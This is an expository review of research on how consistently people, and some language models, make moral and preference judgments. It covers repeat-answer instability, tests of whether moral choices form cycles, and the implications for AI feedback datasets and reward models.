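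People appear more stable on these dilemmas than on controversial kidney pairs, but that may be partly because the scale let them avoid choosing. Another 11% of answers moved onto or off the midpoint. If the question had forced a choice and half of those moves had become switches, the average switch rate would have been 19.5% and the instability about 11%.

The conversion also assumes that everyone is equally unsure about every dilemma. If people instead answer 28% of the dilemmas at random and always give the same answer to the others, they will again switch 14% of the time, but their average instability will be 14%, not 8%. Asking each question only twice isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

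Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that the switching was spread across many participants rather than concentrated in a few erratic ones. Among participants, 46% never switched sides, 33% switched on one dilemma, and 16% switched on two. If everyone had the same 14% chance of switching on each dilemma, the expected shares would be 40%, 40% and 16%, which is quite close to what they observed.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also tested whether people had changed their minds for a reason. A week later, 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time. Those who had switched between the first two occasions had about five times the odds of switching again as those who hadn't, which the researchers take as evidence that the changes mostly didn't last. Only 19% of the switches between the first two occasions came from people who reported changing their minds after thinking or talking about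 a dilemma.

The answers from the third occasion are consistent with some lasting changes. If people answer independently each time, with fixed probabilities, half of those who have just switched will switch back. If they have all settled on a new view, almost none will. The odds and the overall switch rate imply, very roughly, that a third of those who had switched then switched back. Most of the switching was probably temporary, but some people may have changed their minds without being able to say why.

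People's ratings of sacrificial dilemmas were not unusually stable or unstable, though the dilemmas may seem too artificial to represent other moral questions. The correlation between a person's ratings on the first two occasions averaged 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite correlations between 0.46 and 0.82 for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks about general moral statements. The comparison is loose because the studies used different scales and intervals.

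### Similar prompts in AI feedback data

None of these experiments involved chatbot responses. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing collections of AI feedback for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person. PluriHarms contains harm ratings, while in PRISM people converse with chatbots and score their responses. A pair counted as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 19.9% of pairs were inconsistent (136 of 683), compared with 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673).

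Ghafouri and colleagues used different definitions of "similar" for PRISM and PluriHarms, so their results don't show that people are less consistent about harm than about chat in general. They measured similarity with a language model, with 1 meaning that two prompts are the same, and required at least 0.9 in PRISM. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold there to 0.7. People have more reason to give different ratings to prompts that are less alike.

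Both rates also include pairs whose scores ought to differ. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the scores may differ at least partly because the responses differ in quality. An appendix gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same 0.9 threshold, but among 43,933 pairs, many of which probably contain different responses to the same prompt.

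In PluriHarms, the 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. For four of these pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find one prompt more harmful than the other. One of the four compares a question about how a school records grades with a question about the personal details it keeps on pupils. Roughly two-thirds of the 240 inconsistencies came from these four pairs.

The three remaining pairs, which the researchers considered equivalent, are a better test. Across these pairs, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

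Readers may not see even the reactor prompts as equivalent. One, which explicitly mentions ignoring alarms, had an average harm rating of 80, and the other had 65. That gap is too large to blame on random wavering, which would mostly cancel out over 91 people. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Without the reactor pair, the rate falls from 16.7% to 13%. These results measure how much people react to wording, not how often a person answers an identical question differently.

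PRISM contains some true repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person scored a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view.

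The researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent, so 25 out of 44 is not an estimate of how often annotators lack opinions. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgment that nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about a greeting, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes.

The finding that excluding inconsistent raters reverses 18.6% of PluriHarms majority labels doesn't come from repeated questions either. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. But PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe requests, so a rater who judges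 by severity and pays little attention to topic could be entirely consistent and still get a ratio near 1.

The 18.6% is also hard to reconcile with the counts behind it. In a simulation with panels of five raters, the majority label changed on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half and on 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, the first count is about 11%. The two counts together make 18.7%, but the second comes from panels of the less consistent raters, so it doesn't measure the effect of excluding them.

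The kidney experiments, the dilemmas and the PluriHarms ratings don't measure how often people change their answer when asked again which of two responses is more helpful. The most widely used preference datasets can't measure this either, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note. So those datasets can't show whether annotators change their answers more often about harm than about helpfulness.

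Measuring how often annotators switch would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. If annotators switched on 15% of the 500 repeats, the margin of error would be about 3 points. A developer who did this for both criteria could detect a moderate difference between them. The repeats would be less useful for judging individual annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per annotator, but even with 20, one person's switch rate has a margin of error of about 16 points.

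### Why people change their answers

People waver most when they find two options about equally good. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then used the weights to score both patients in each pair. On controversial pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (correlation 0.43). This result is partly circular. The choices used to estimate the weights included the repeated pairs, so wavering on a pair would itself tend to shrink the gap between its scores.

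Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the weights from the other comparisons, and still found that people's answers were less stable on pairs with a small gap, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. The number of differences seems to matter less than whether they balance out. In one of Study Two's uncontroversial pairs, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs, yet stability was 99%.

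Boerstler and colleagues point out that close comparisons are the most informative about how a person trades one consideration against another, but also produce the least reliable answers. If developers modeling a person's values remove these comparisons because the answers are unstable, they lose the best evidence about those trade-offs.

Inattention explains little of the instability in Boerstler's Study Two. If participants had chosen without looking on 10% of presentations, they would have picked the unpopular patient 5% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs. They did so less than 1% of the time, so careless choices can account for only about one point of the 12 to 14 points of instability on the controversial pairs. Participants also took longer when they went against their usual choice. On the pair that split 53–47, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds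 for their usual answers.

People may also form some of their answers on the spot, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. In PRISM, for example, one person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral response about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. In the kidney studies, reordering the features could have had a similar effect by drawing attention to a different one. Some of the instability there may therefore come from the layout rather than from a change in people's views between days.

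Another possibility is that a person holds conflicting values and the question doesn't let them express this. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) model such a person mathematically. Each value, which they call a priority, gives its own consistent ranking of the options. Someone deciding whom a runaway trolley should spare might want both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family. If the choice is between 1,000 strangers and their mother, both priorities matter greatly and favor opposite choices.

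Flanigan and Si distinguish this conflict from indifference, in which no priority gives a reason to prefer either option. Their example is whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. People who have to choose may answer arbitrarily in both situations. The Bradley–Terry model reduces all the reasons on both sides to one difference in score, so it treats conflict and indifference alike.

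A small change to one option could distinguish indifference from a conflict between priorities. Suppose a participant wavers between two kidney patients, and the researcher then adds a year to one patient's life expectancy. If the participant was indifferent, the extra year should decide the choice. If two strong priorities were in conflict, they still will be, and the participant will probably keep wavering. The kidney experiments didn't include this test. The longer response times fit conflict better than indifference, although a close decision on a single scale can also take time.

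Some priorities can make a person look inconsistent even when they know what they want. Flanigan and Si give the example of someone who wants a decision rule to avoid harming one group disproportionately. Whether that person would spare a group in one case depends on what the rule does in the others. In a kidney study, a participant who wants both older and younger patients to receive a fair share might deliberately choose the younger patient in one session and the older in the next, which would be counted as wavering in a measure of response stability.

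Flanigan and Si have not measured how common either problem is. They tested their model on simulated people. Forcing undecided ones to choose made an algorithm's estimates of their priorities much less accurate on some measures and modestly less accurate on others. When they could say they were undecided, the algorithm needed considerably fewer questions, even if they didn't say whether they were conflicted or indifferent. Real annotators might use this option less carefully, for instance to avoid thinking about a hard comparison.

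## Laboratory tests of whether moral choices form cycles

Boerstler and colleagues found that participants changed their answers on controversial kidney-allocation pairs 10% to 18% of the time. A person who did so on every pair would produce accidental cycles in 9% to 15% of triads, according to the e(1 − e) formula.

Accidental cycles become hard to avoid with more options. Seven options form 21 pairs and 35 triads, so the same error rates would produce three to five cyclic triads per person. About 22% of people with a 10% error rate would make all 21 choices without a cycle, compared with 6% of those with an 18% error rate. An experimenter who asked each question once and called everyone with a cycle irrational would be wrong about most of them.

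Asking each question several times reduces response errors and the cycles they produce. If a researcher asks three times and keeps the majority answer, an error rate of 10% to 18% falls to about 3% to 9%, and the expected share of cyclic triads falls to 3% to 8%. More repetitions lower both rates further, except on pairs where the person is almost evenly divided and even 20 answers can easily give the wrong majority.

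### An index that called too many people intransitive

Psychologists' debate about how to test for cycles has mostly concerned gambling experiments. In one brain-imaging experiment, Kalenscher and colleagues had 30 people choose between gambles in which larger prizes had lower chances of winning. There were five gambles, which made ten pairs, and each person judged every pair 20 times. They calculated an "index of intransitivity" for each person and classed 18 of the 30 as intransitive.

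Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the index wasn't based on any model of how people choose. They reanalysed the data by testing which models of choice were likely to have produced each set of 200 answers. Someone with transitive preferences might have one fixed ranking and make errors, or shift between several rankings, while someone with circular preferences might compare gambles on one feature at a time and ignore small differences. They also included a model that allows any pattern of choices.

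They classified 14 people as transitive and 7 under models that allow cycles, and found too little evidence to classify the other 9. Of the 18 people previously classified as intransitive by the index, only 6 were classified under models that allow cycles, while 3 were transitive and 9 couldn't be classified. The 7 people don't necessarily have circular preferences, because those models allow cycles but don't require them.

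The index also ranked people in the wrong order. One person had a high score of 0.42, but a transitive model fitted their answers well. Another barely reached the cut-off of 0.30, yet their answers were less than a thousandth as probable under either transitive model as under the unrestricted model.

### Three models of a person with transitive preferences

Later experiments on moral choices use three models, each of which makes a different allowance for inconsistent answers.

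- **The weak utility model** gives a person one fixed ranking, which the person must follow at least half the time on every pair.
- **The high-certainty model** also gives the person one ranking but allows far fewer errors. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, require choices to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.
- **The general random utility model** gives the person several rankings, perhaps because mood or attention changes. The person draws one for each choice and follows it without error.

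Random utility has a simple test for three options. Any ranking of A, B and C makes one or two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" true. If a person switches between rankings, the average number of true statements must therefore lie between one and two. This means that the percentages of choices for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to between 100% and 200%. With more options, every set of three must pass this test, and with six or more there are further conditions.

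The table shows how the models apply to some possible choice percentages. The last column shows whether Bradley–Terry scores could reproduce all three percentages, allowing for rounding.

| A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak utility | High certainty | Random utility | Bradley–Terry scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 99.7% | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fit |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fit |
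| 70% | 70% | 60% | Fits | Fails | Fits | Fail |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fail |
| 60% | 60% | 40% | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fail |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fail |

Wasson and colleagues use the fourth and fifth rows to show that neither weak utility nor random utility implies the other. In the fourth row, no majority goes against the ranking A, B, C, but the percentages around the circle add up to 250%, which is too high for a mixture of rankings to explain. In the fifth, the majority choices form a cycle, but a mixture of rankings can explain them because the percentages add up to only 180%. Only the last row rules out every kind of transitive person in the table.

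The third row shows that a reward model needs more than transitivity.

### Twenty-eight people and seven moral principles

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the three models to moral judgments in *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, which they describe as the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. Participants chose between violations of two different principles, drawn from a set of seven: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers used repeated trials to estimate how often each person chose each option.

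All 28 participants gave answers consistent with both the weak utility model and the random utility model. The high-certainty model did poorly, so Regenwetter and colleagues rejected the idea that people follow a single ranking with few errors. When they compared the models, the random utility model performed best.

With seven options, weak utility is a demanding test. The 21 pairs can produce 2²¹ (about 2.1 million) patterns of majority choices, and only 7! = 5,040 of these are rankings. A person whose majority choices were random would therefore produce a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so luck can't explain why all 28 people passed.

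But random choice is a weak baseline. Wasson and colleagues report that most participants ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad. When people see some violations as plainly worse than others, many of the 21 pairs are easy to judge and unlikely to be part of a cycle. A set of seven violations that people found equally bad would be a harder test.

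Answers that fit a model also do not prove it, because these tests detect strong cycles well but often miss weak ones. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but chooses that way only 60% of the time on each pair. With 20 repetitions per pair, each percentage has a margin of error of about 21 points, so the answers would often look compatible with a ranking. Random utility would fit even if the researchers knew the percentages exactly, because they add up to 180%, which is below the model's limit of 200%.

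The small sample also limits the conclusion. Finding no violations among 28 people is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to one in ten in the population.

The rejection of the high-certainty model fits the kidney experiments, where people gave their usual answer on controversial pairs less than 90% of the time. A person who is nearly certain about 20 pairs and divided on one still violates the model, so the rejection doesn't mean that the participants were erratic throughout.

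The success of random utility is harder to interpret. It suggests that people shift between rankings instead of making errors in applying one, but the comparison also favors models that rule out more patterns. In the gambling data, which had five options, the weak utility model could make a person's answers at most 8.5 times as probable as the model that allows anything (1,024 patterns divided by 120 rankings). Random utility made one participant's answers 19.5 times as probable. When answers fit both models well, random utility can score higher because its predictions are narrower, even without direct evidence that the person's ranking changed.

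### How to end a war

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, tested far more people on a single moral problem. They told 1,745 participants that one country was certain to win a war and asked how it should do so. Bombing civilians would bring a quicker surrender, saving soldiers on both sides. Participants judged 21 scenarios, which varied the number of soldiers at risk and the number saved per civilian killed (about 1.2 to 7). In 15 of them, participants could choose a compromise, with some bombing but less than the maximum.

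Guzmán and colleagues looked for violations of the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of rational choice in economics. In this experiment, the axiom requires that one way of weighing civilians' lives against soldiers' could explain all of a person's choices, with more lives of either kind counting as better.

Two of their scenarios show how a violation can happen. In the first, a participant could sacrifice 3 million civilians to save 6 million soldiers, or choose a compromise that spares 2 million civilians and saves 2 million soldiers. In the second, she could sacrifice 2 million civilians to save 7 million soldiers, or spare the civilians and save no soldiers. Suppose she saves the 6 million soldiers in the first scenario and spares the civilians in the second. No consistent weighting of the two kinds of lives allows both choices, because she preferred saving 6 million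 soldiers to saving 2 million civilians and 2 million soldiers, but then preferred saving 2 million civilians to saving 7 million soldiers.

The test also checks chains of choices, so one participant could commit up to 152 violations. The share of participants with no violations was 71% when neither civilians nor soldiers had wanted the war, 77% when the civilians supported it, and 78% when the soldiers had volunteered. Participants who answered at random would have had a median of 61 violations.

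As a tougher benchmark, Guzmán and colleagues also built simulated participants by drawing each of the 21 answers from a different, randomly chosen person. On average, these simulated participants responded to the number of lives at stake just as real people did, but they had a median of 45 violations, and almost none had zero. The real participants' consistency must therefore come from each person's own way of weighing lives, not just from a general tendency to save more soldiers when bombing is more effective.

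The 71% to 78% includes people who gave the same extreme answer to every scenario. Someone who never sacrifices a civilian can't violate the axiom, even if they gave their answers little thought. Among participants who chose at least one compromise, 58% to 64% had no violations. This range better measures how well people handle a trade-off, and it is still far above either benchmark.

The remaining participants are not necessarily irrational, because one mistake can produce many violations, just as it can produce many cyclic triads. Guzmán and colleagues took the answers of people without violations and changed one answer at random. After this change, only 39% of the simulated participants still had no violations, and about a tenth had 15 or more.

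The war dilemma is a weaker test of cycles than of consistency in general. Participants weighed only two quantities, civilians and soldiers, at a fixed exchange rate in each scenario. Economists have shown that, in problems of this kind, any cycle of choices includes two that directly contradict each other. Apart from the effects of rounding, the experiment therefore couldn't detect someone whose choices are consistent between any two scenarios but form a cycle across three. Judging chatbot responses involves more than two features, with no stated exchange rate between features such as danger and rudeness.

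Participants also weighed lives differently depending on the story. On average, they gave civilians 61% of the total weight when neither group had wanted the war, 80% when the soldiers had volunteered and 49% when the civilians supported the war. They had a reason to do this, since people who choose to fight have accepted some of the risk. If Guzmán and colleagues had pooled answers across stories, they would have found contradictions that people had not made within any one story.

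### A shortcut that can lead to cycles

In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018) found that people chose less coherently when they had to weigh the number of patients against how ill the patients were. They asked 82 people in London which of two groups the National Health Service should treat. Each description gave the size of the group and its members' health if untreated, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health). Treatment would restore everyone in the chosen group to perfect health. Participants made each of 16 such choices three times.

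The researchers suspected that many people would use a shortcut to avoid the trade-off. A person using it first checks whether one option is at least as good on both features and better on one, and chooses that option if so. Otherwise, if the options seem similar on just one feature, the person ignores that feature and decides by the other. If the options seem similar on both features or neither, the person has to decide some other way.

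An invented example shows how the shortcut can produce a cycle:

| Group | People | Health if untreated | Total health restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 0.95 | 1.3 |
| B | 14 | 0.90 | 1.4 |
| C | 10 | 0.85 | 1.5 |

A person who sees little difference between 0.95 and 0.90 will treat A instead of B, because A has 26 people and B has 14. The same reasoning favours B over C. But the gap between 0.95 and 0.85 may be too large to ignore, so the person may treat the sicker group C instead of A. These three choices form a cycle even though the person made none of them by mistake.

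Each of these choices is also hard to defend on its own. In the example, a person who wants to restore as much health as possible should choose C over B and B over A, and so should a person who gives priority to the worst off. A person using the shortcut instead chooses the larger and healthier group in both comparisons.

Voorhoeve and colleagues built their test on this conflict. In some pairs, the two groups faced similar levels of harm but differed in size, and treating the larger group would restore less health in total. In other pairs, the groups clearly differed in both harm and size. They expected people who use the shortcut to choose the larger group in pairs with similar harm and the sicker group in the rest. A person who always saves the greater number, or always helps the sickest, wouldn't switch this way.

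Voorhoeve and colleagues concluded that slightly more than 40% of participants used the shortcut. They also looked for breaches of transitivity, and they report that the shortcut led to choices that conflict with formal theories of rationality and with every standard theory of justice. The 40% figure is the share of participants who used the shortcut, whether or not their choices formed a cycle, so it does not show that two-fifths of people have circular moral preferences.

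Research on gambling gives the finding some support. According to Voorhoeve and colleagues, about a third of the people in the psychologist Amos Tversky's experiments gave less weight to features on which the options were similar, and these people were prone to violate transitivity. In the reanalysis by Brown and colleagues, a related rule, comparing one feature at a time and ignoring small differences, best described 4 of the 30 participants.

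Voorhoeve and colleagues argue that we shouldn't trust moral judgments in cases that invite the shortcut. One could reply that people have good reason to ignore a small difference in health. The scale came from surveys, and people might reasonably doubt that it's precise enough to distinguish 0.95 from 0.91. The researchers told participants that equal steps on the scale always benefited a person equally, but participants may not have believed it. This reply makes the individual choices seem more reasonable, but it doesn't remove the cycle, because two differences that each seem negligible can add up to one that doesn't.

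Researchers could test whether annotators fall into the same pattern by using a chain of chatbot responses, each slightly more dangerous and slightly more polite than the last.

### Inconsistencies that are not cycles

People can be inconsistent about ethics in ways that don't involve transitivity. For example, they may change their choice between two options when a third is added, even though nobody would pick the third. Hao and Lewis (2024) studied this in *Ethical choice reversals* using plans for rescuing people after a disaster, modelled on an earlier experiment with gambles.

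In one set of gambles, a person can take a 40% chance of $25 or a 30% chance of $33. The researcher then adds a decoy, a 40% chance of $22. The decoy is clearly worse than the first gamble, which offers a larger prize at the same odds, but it isn't clearly worse than the second. This decoy tends to make the first gamble more popular. A different decoy, clearly worse than the second gamble but not the first, tends to make the second more popular. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

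Hao and Lewis gave their rescue plans the same probabilities and values as the gambles and found nearly the same pattern. Because they always showed three options and changed only the decoy, the number of options can't explain the result. They also compared each participant's choices across different decoys, so the reversals occurred within individuals and not only in group averages.

Attraction effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between A and B shouldn't depend on some other option D. They don't violate transitivity, because a person's choices between pairs of rescue plans could all fit one consistent ranking even if adding a decoy as a third plan changes which one they choose.

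A decoy can't affect a comparison if the annotator sees only two responses, as in HH-RLHF. It could affect projects such as BeaverTails, in which annotators ranked several responses at once. A poor response that resembles one of the better ones might lead annotators to rank that better response above its rival. The effect probably depends on how clear the flaw is, because a decoy works only on people who see that it is worse than the response it resembles. Hao and Lewis found that reversals varied between ethical scenarios, partly because participants disagreed about which features were better.

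Answers can also change with how researchers ask the question. Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*, 2024) ran six studies, with 719 participants in total, comparing two acts: directly killing one person to save many others, and indirectly killing one person to save a few. Participants rated the direct killing as worse when they judged each act separately, but rated the indirect killing as worse when they judged the two side by side.

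Landy and colleagues found further reversals with a method called matching, in which people adjust one option until it is as good as the other. Participants' answers more often favoured the direct killing that saved many when they matched the acts than when they chose between them or rated them. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* reports similar reversals in judgments about medicine. Its explanation is that numbers stand out more when people match options or evaluate them side by side, while qualities that are hard to express in numbers stand out more when people choose, give ratings, or evaluate one option at a time.

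These reversals violate procedure invariance, the condition that equivalent ways of asking should give the same order. Again, they need not violate transitivity. A person might have one complete ranking of acts when judging them separately and another when comparing them. Cycles could then appear only if a researcher mixed answers from both methods.

Preference datasets use both methods, with separate scores in HelpSteer2 and direct comparisons in MultiPref. If people judge harm as they judged the two killings, a developer who switched methods could get opposite labels for the same pair of responses, and collecting more labels with the same method wouldn't reveal the problem.

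### Language models on the same moral choices

Developers also use language models to help label preference data, as in PKU-SafeRLHF, so cycles in a model's judgments matter too. Wasson and colleagues tested five models on the seven principles from the study of 28 people. They took descriptions of moral violations from *Moral foundations vignettes* (Clifford, Iyengar and colleagues, 2015) and asked the models which of two situations was morally worse.

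The models had to answer "1" or "2". Wasson and colleagues read off the probability that a model assigned to each answer instead of asking each question many times. They sorted the situations into six groups by severity and presented every pair within each group in both orders. That gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model, or 60 sets in all.

The weak utility model fitted 36 of the 60 sets (60%), random utility fitted 13 (22%), and high certainty fitted 8 (13%). GPT-5.2 did best, with weak utility fitting 10 of its 12 sets and high certainty fitting 6. For DeepSeek V3.2, weak utility fitted 9 sets but high certainty fitted none, so its choices usually followed a ranking, but often only weakly. Random utility fitted none of the sets from Llama 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

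The models' pass rate of 60% is far above the 0.24% expected from random majority choices, although Wasson and colleagues emphasise how often the models failed. The test was also stricter than the one for people. Because the researchers knew each probability exactly, they made no allowance for chance, and a set failed if even one pair went against the ranking by 50.1% to 49.9%. Random utility is especially hard for a confident model to satisfy. If a model chooses A over B 98% of the time, B over C 98% and A over C 90%, it clearly ranks A first, B second and C third, but the percentages around the circle add up to 206%, above the limit of 200%.

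More troubling, reversing the order of the two situations changed the ranking, or the set of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. In one group of situations, Grok 4.1 Fast ranked physical care as the most serious principle to violate in one order and as the second least serious in the other. A developer who uses such a model to compare responses may get a label that depends on which response came first.

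When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, most of the problems disappeared, and four of the five models (all except Llama 4) fitted both weak utility and random utility. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. But each model's average order didn't match its order in any individual set.

Averaging across just two sets can give three options a ranking that appears in neither set. Suppose that in the first set a model picks A over B 45% of the time, B over C 95% and A over C 95%, so its order is B, A, C. In the second set it picks A over B 95% of the time, B over C 45% and A over C 95%, so its order is A, C, B. The averages are 70%, 70% and 95%, which give the order A, B, C.

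Averaging over the two presentation orders is a standard way to cancel a preference for whichever option comes first. Averaging over severity can mislead, because it combines answers to different moral questions. Wasson and colleagues did both, so their result doesn't show how much of the apparent ranking came from removing a bias and how much from mixing questions.

Differences in severity may also explain the shared ranking at the top and bottom. Human raters had scored the violations of physical care as more severe than the violations of loyalty in all six groups. A model that judged only severity would therefore tend to rank physical care above loyalty, regardless of how it would rank the principles themselves.

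The comparison between models and people also depends on whether answers are averaged. Wasson and colleagues cite the study of 28 people as an example of research that pools answers across items, conditions or blocks. On pooled answers, all 28 people and four of the five models had transitive preferences, so the difference between them is much smaller than the 60% figure for individual sets suggests. The pooled answers also don't show whether people's choices between particular situations were as orderly as their average ranking of the principles.

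Wasson and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off because they couldn't extract comparable probabilities after a model had reasoned. Models that reason before answering might be more consistent, or might give different answers each time. The researchers also had to leave out Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't provide the probabilities they needed.

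## Cycles that come from combining people or criteria

In the laboratory tests, most people's choices fitted a consistent ranking. But when people's rankings differ, their combined choices can still form a cycle. One person's choices can also form a cycle when they combine several criteria, even if they rank responses consistently on each one. Preference datasets combine many people's choices, so they could contain cycles even if very few annotators have circular preferences.

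### Three annotators and three responses

Suppose a user asks how to remove a wasps' nest at home, and an assistant could give one of three responses:

- Response A falsely claims that people can't do this themselves, and lists local pest controllers.
- Response B says accurately that it is possible but dangerous, and declines to explain how.
- Response C gives full instructions, but exaggerates how well the spray works.

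Three annotators rank the responses by harm. Each has a different main concern.

| Annotator's main concern | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | A | B | C |
| False information | B | C | A |
| Leaving the user without help | C | A | B |

Suppose three annotators compare A, B and C. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A developer who keeps the majority answer for each pair gets a cycle, even though each annotator's own preferences are consistent. This is known as Condorcet's voting paradox. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections.

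If every ranking is equally likely, three annotators can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A majority cycle requires the three rankings in the table or their three reversals. Each set can be assigned to the annotators in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) give a cycle. The chance rises to 6.9% with five annotators and approaches 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

These rates are well below the 25% expected from coin flips because each annotator's three choices have to fit one ranking. If different people judged each pair, the three majorities would be independent, and random rankings would produce cycles 25% of the time.

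Real annotators don't rank at random, so the random-ranking figures are a reference point rather than an estimate for harmlessness data. If more than half of the annotators share a ranking, the majority follows it on every pair and no cycle is possible. A cycle is also impossible with an odd number of annotators if the responses differ only in how cautious they are and each annotator prefers responses closer to their own ideal level of caution. But if a third of a large population held each of the rankings in the table, a majority cycle would be almost certain.

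### One annotator and three criteria

A single annotator can produce the same cycle by judging the three responses on harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness. Response A is the most harmless because it steers the user away from the nest, B is the most honest, and C is the most helpful. The full rankings match those in the table, with criteria in place of annotators.

If an annotator compares responses on harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty and chooses whichever wins on more criteria, the choices can form a cycle even when the ranking on each criterion is consistent. For example, if A beats B on harmlessness and helpfulness, B beats C on harmlessness and honesty, and C beats A on honesty and helpfulness, the annotator will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

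The cycle comes from how the annotator combines the criteria. Suppose the annotator instead gives each response three points for first place on a criterion, two for second and one for third, and counts harmlessness double. A gets 9 points, B gets 8 and C gets 7. Any fixed weighting gives each response one total, and totals can't form a cycle. For the same reason, a reward model that scores several criteria and adds the scores can't represent a cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes this limitation in models that split a reward into helpfulness, harmlessness and other parts.

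Asking about each criterion separately, as the Peking University projects did, keeps cycles caused by combining criteria out of the separate labels. These cycles can still appear when annotators answer an overall question or when a developer mixes labels from different criteria. The lower agreement on Safe RLHF's overall question doesn't show that anyone's choices were circular.

### Datasets that can't show a cycle

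The main harmlessness datasets rarely contain three responses to the same prompt with a separate choice between each pair, so researchers can hardly count cycles in them.

In HH-RLHF, workers normally continued the conversation after each choice, so the next comparison had a different context and two new responses. The ranked lists in BeaverTails rule out cycles in one person's choices. Researchers could look for collective cycles in such data only if at least three people had ranked the same responses and their individual rankings were available.

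For PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators saw two responses at a time. To build each pair, Ji and colleagues generated one response to a prompt and ten candidates for the second. They kept the three candidates least similar to the first response, checked them for garbled text, and randomly chose one of those remaining as its partner. They repeated this at various temperatures, but each first response still had only one partner. If no response appeared in more than one pair, the procedure produced no complete triads.

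We can't quite tell from the dataset's size whether responses were reused. It has 265,000 responses to 44,600 prompts, or about six per prompt. It also has 166,800 comparisons, or 3.7 per prompt. Six responses can form only three pairs without overlap, so 3.7 different pairs per prompt would imply reuse. But the 166,800 includes the separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the overall judgments. If it counts each pair once for each type, there are only 1.9 pairs per prompt, which fits the procedure described.

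Comparing each item many times isn't enough to reveal cycles either. Chawla and colleagues took their jokes from a collection of 4,030 in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five people judged each pair. If the jokes were paired at random, only about 370 of the 10.9 billion possible triads would have all three pairs compared. Spreading comparisons this thinly makes sense for researchers who want to rank many items with few comparisons, but it leaves almost no triads in which a cycle could be found.

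### Cycles built from UltraFeedback

Researchers have constructed preference cycles from UltraFeedback to test reward models on them. The dataset has four responses to each prompt, with separate ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. These ratings come from AI feedback, although *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes its test as predicting human preferences.

The paper looked for three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. In its example, A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. This requires very little conflict between the criteria, because the responses rank C, A, B on honesty and the only other requirement is that B is more helpful than C. The paper made four datasets this way, each with 216 to 363 instances and each leaving out one of the four criteria.

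These datasets show that such cycles can be constructed, but their size doesn't indicate how often people's choices are cyclic, because a researcher who can pick the criterion for each pair will find cycles easily. Suppose three criteria rank three responses independently and at random. A vote among the criteria produces a cycle 5.6% of the time, just as with three annotators. But a researcher who assigns a different criterion to each pair can construct a cycle 81% of the time (174 of 216 combinations). This fails only if all three rankings are identical, or if two are identical and the third differs by one swap of neighbouring responses. Real ratings are probably correlated and often tied, which would make cycles harder to construct.

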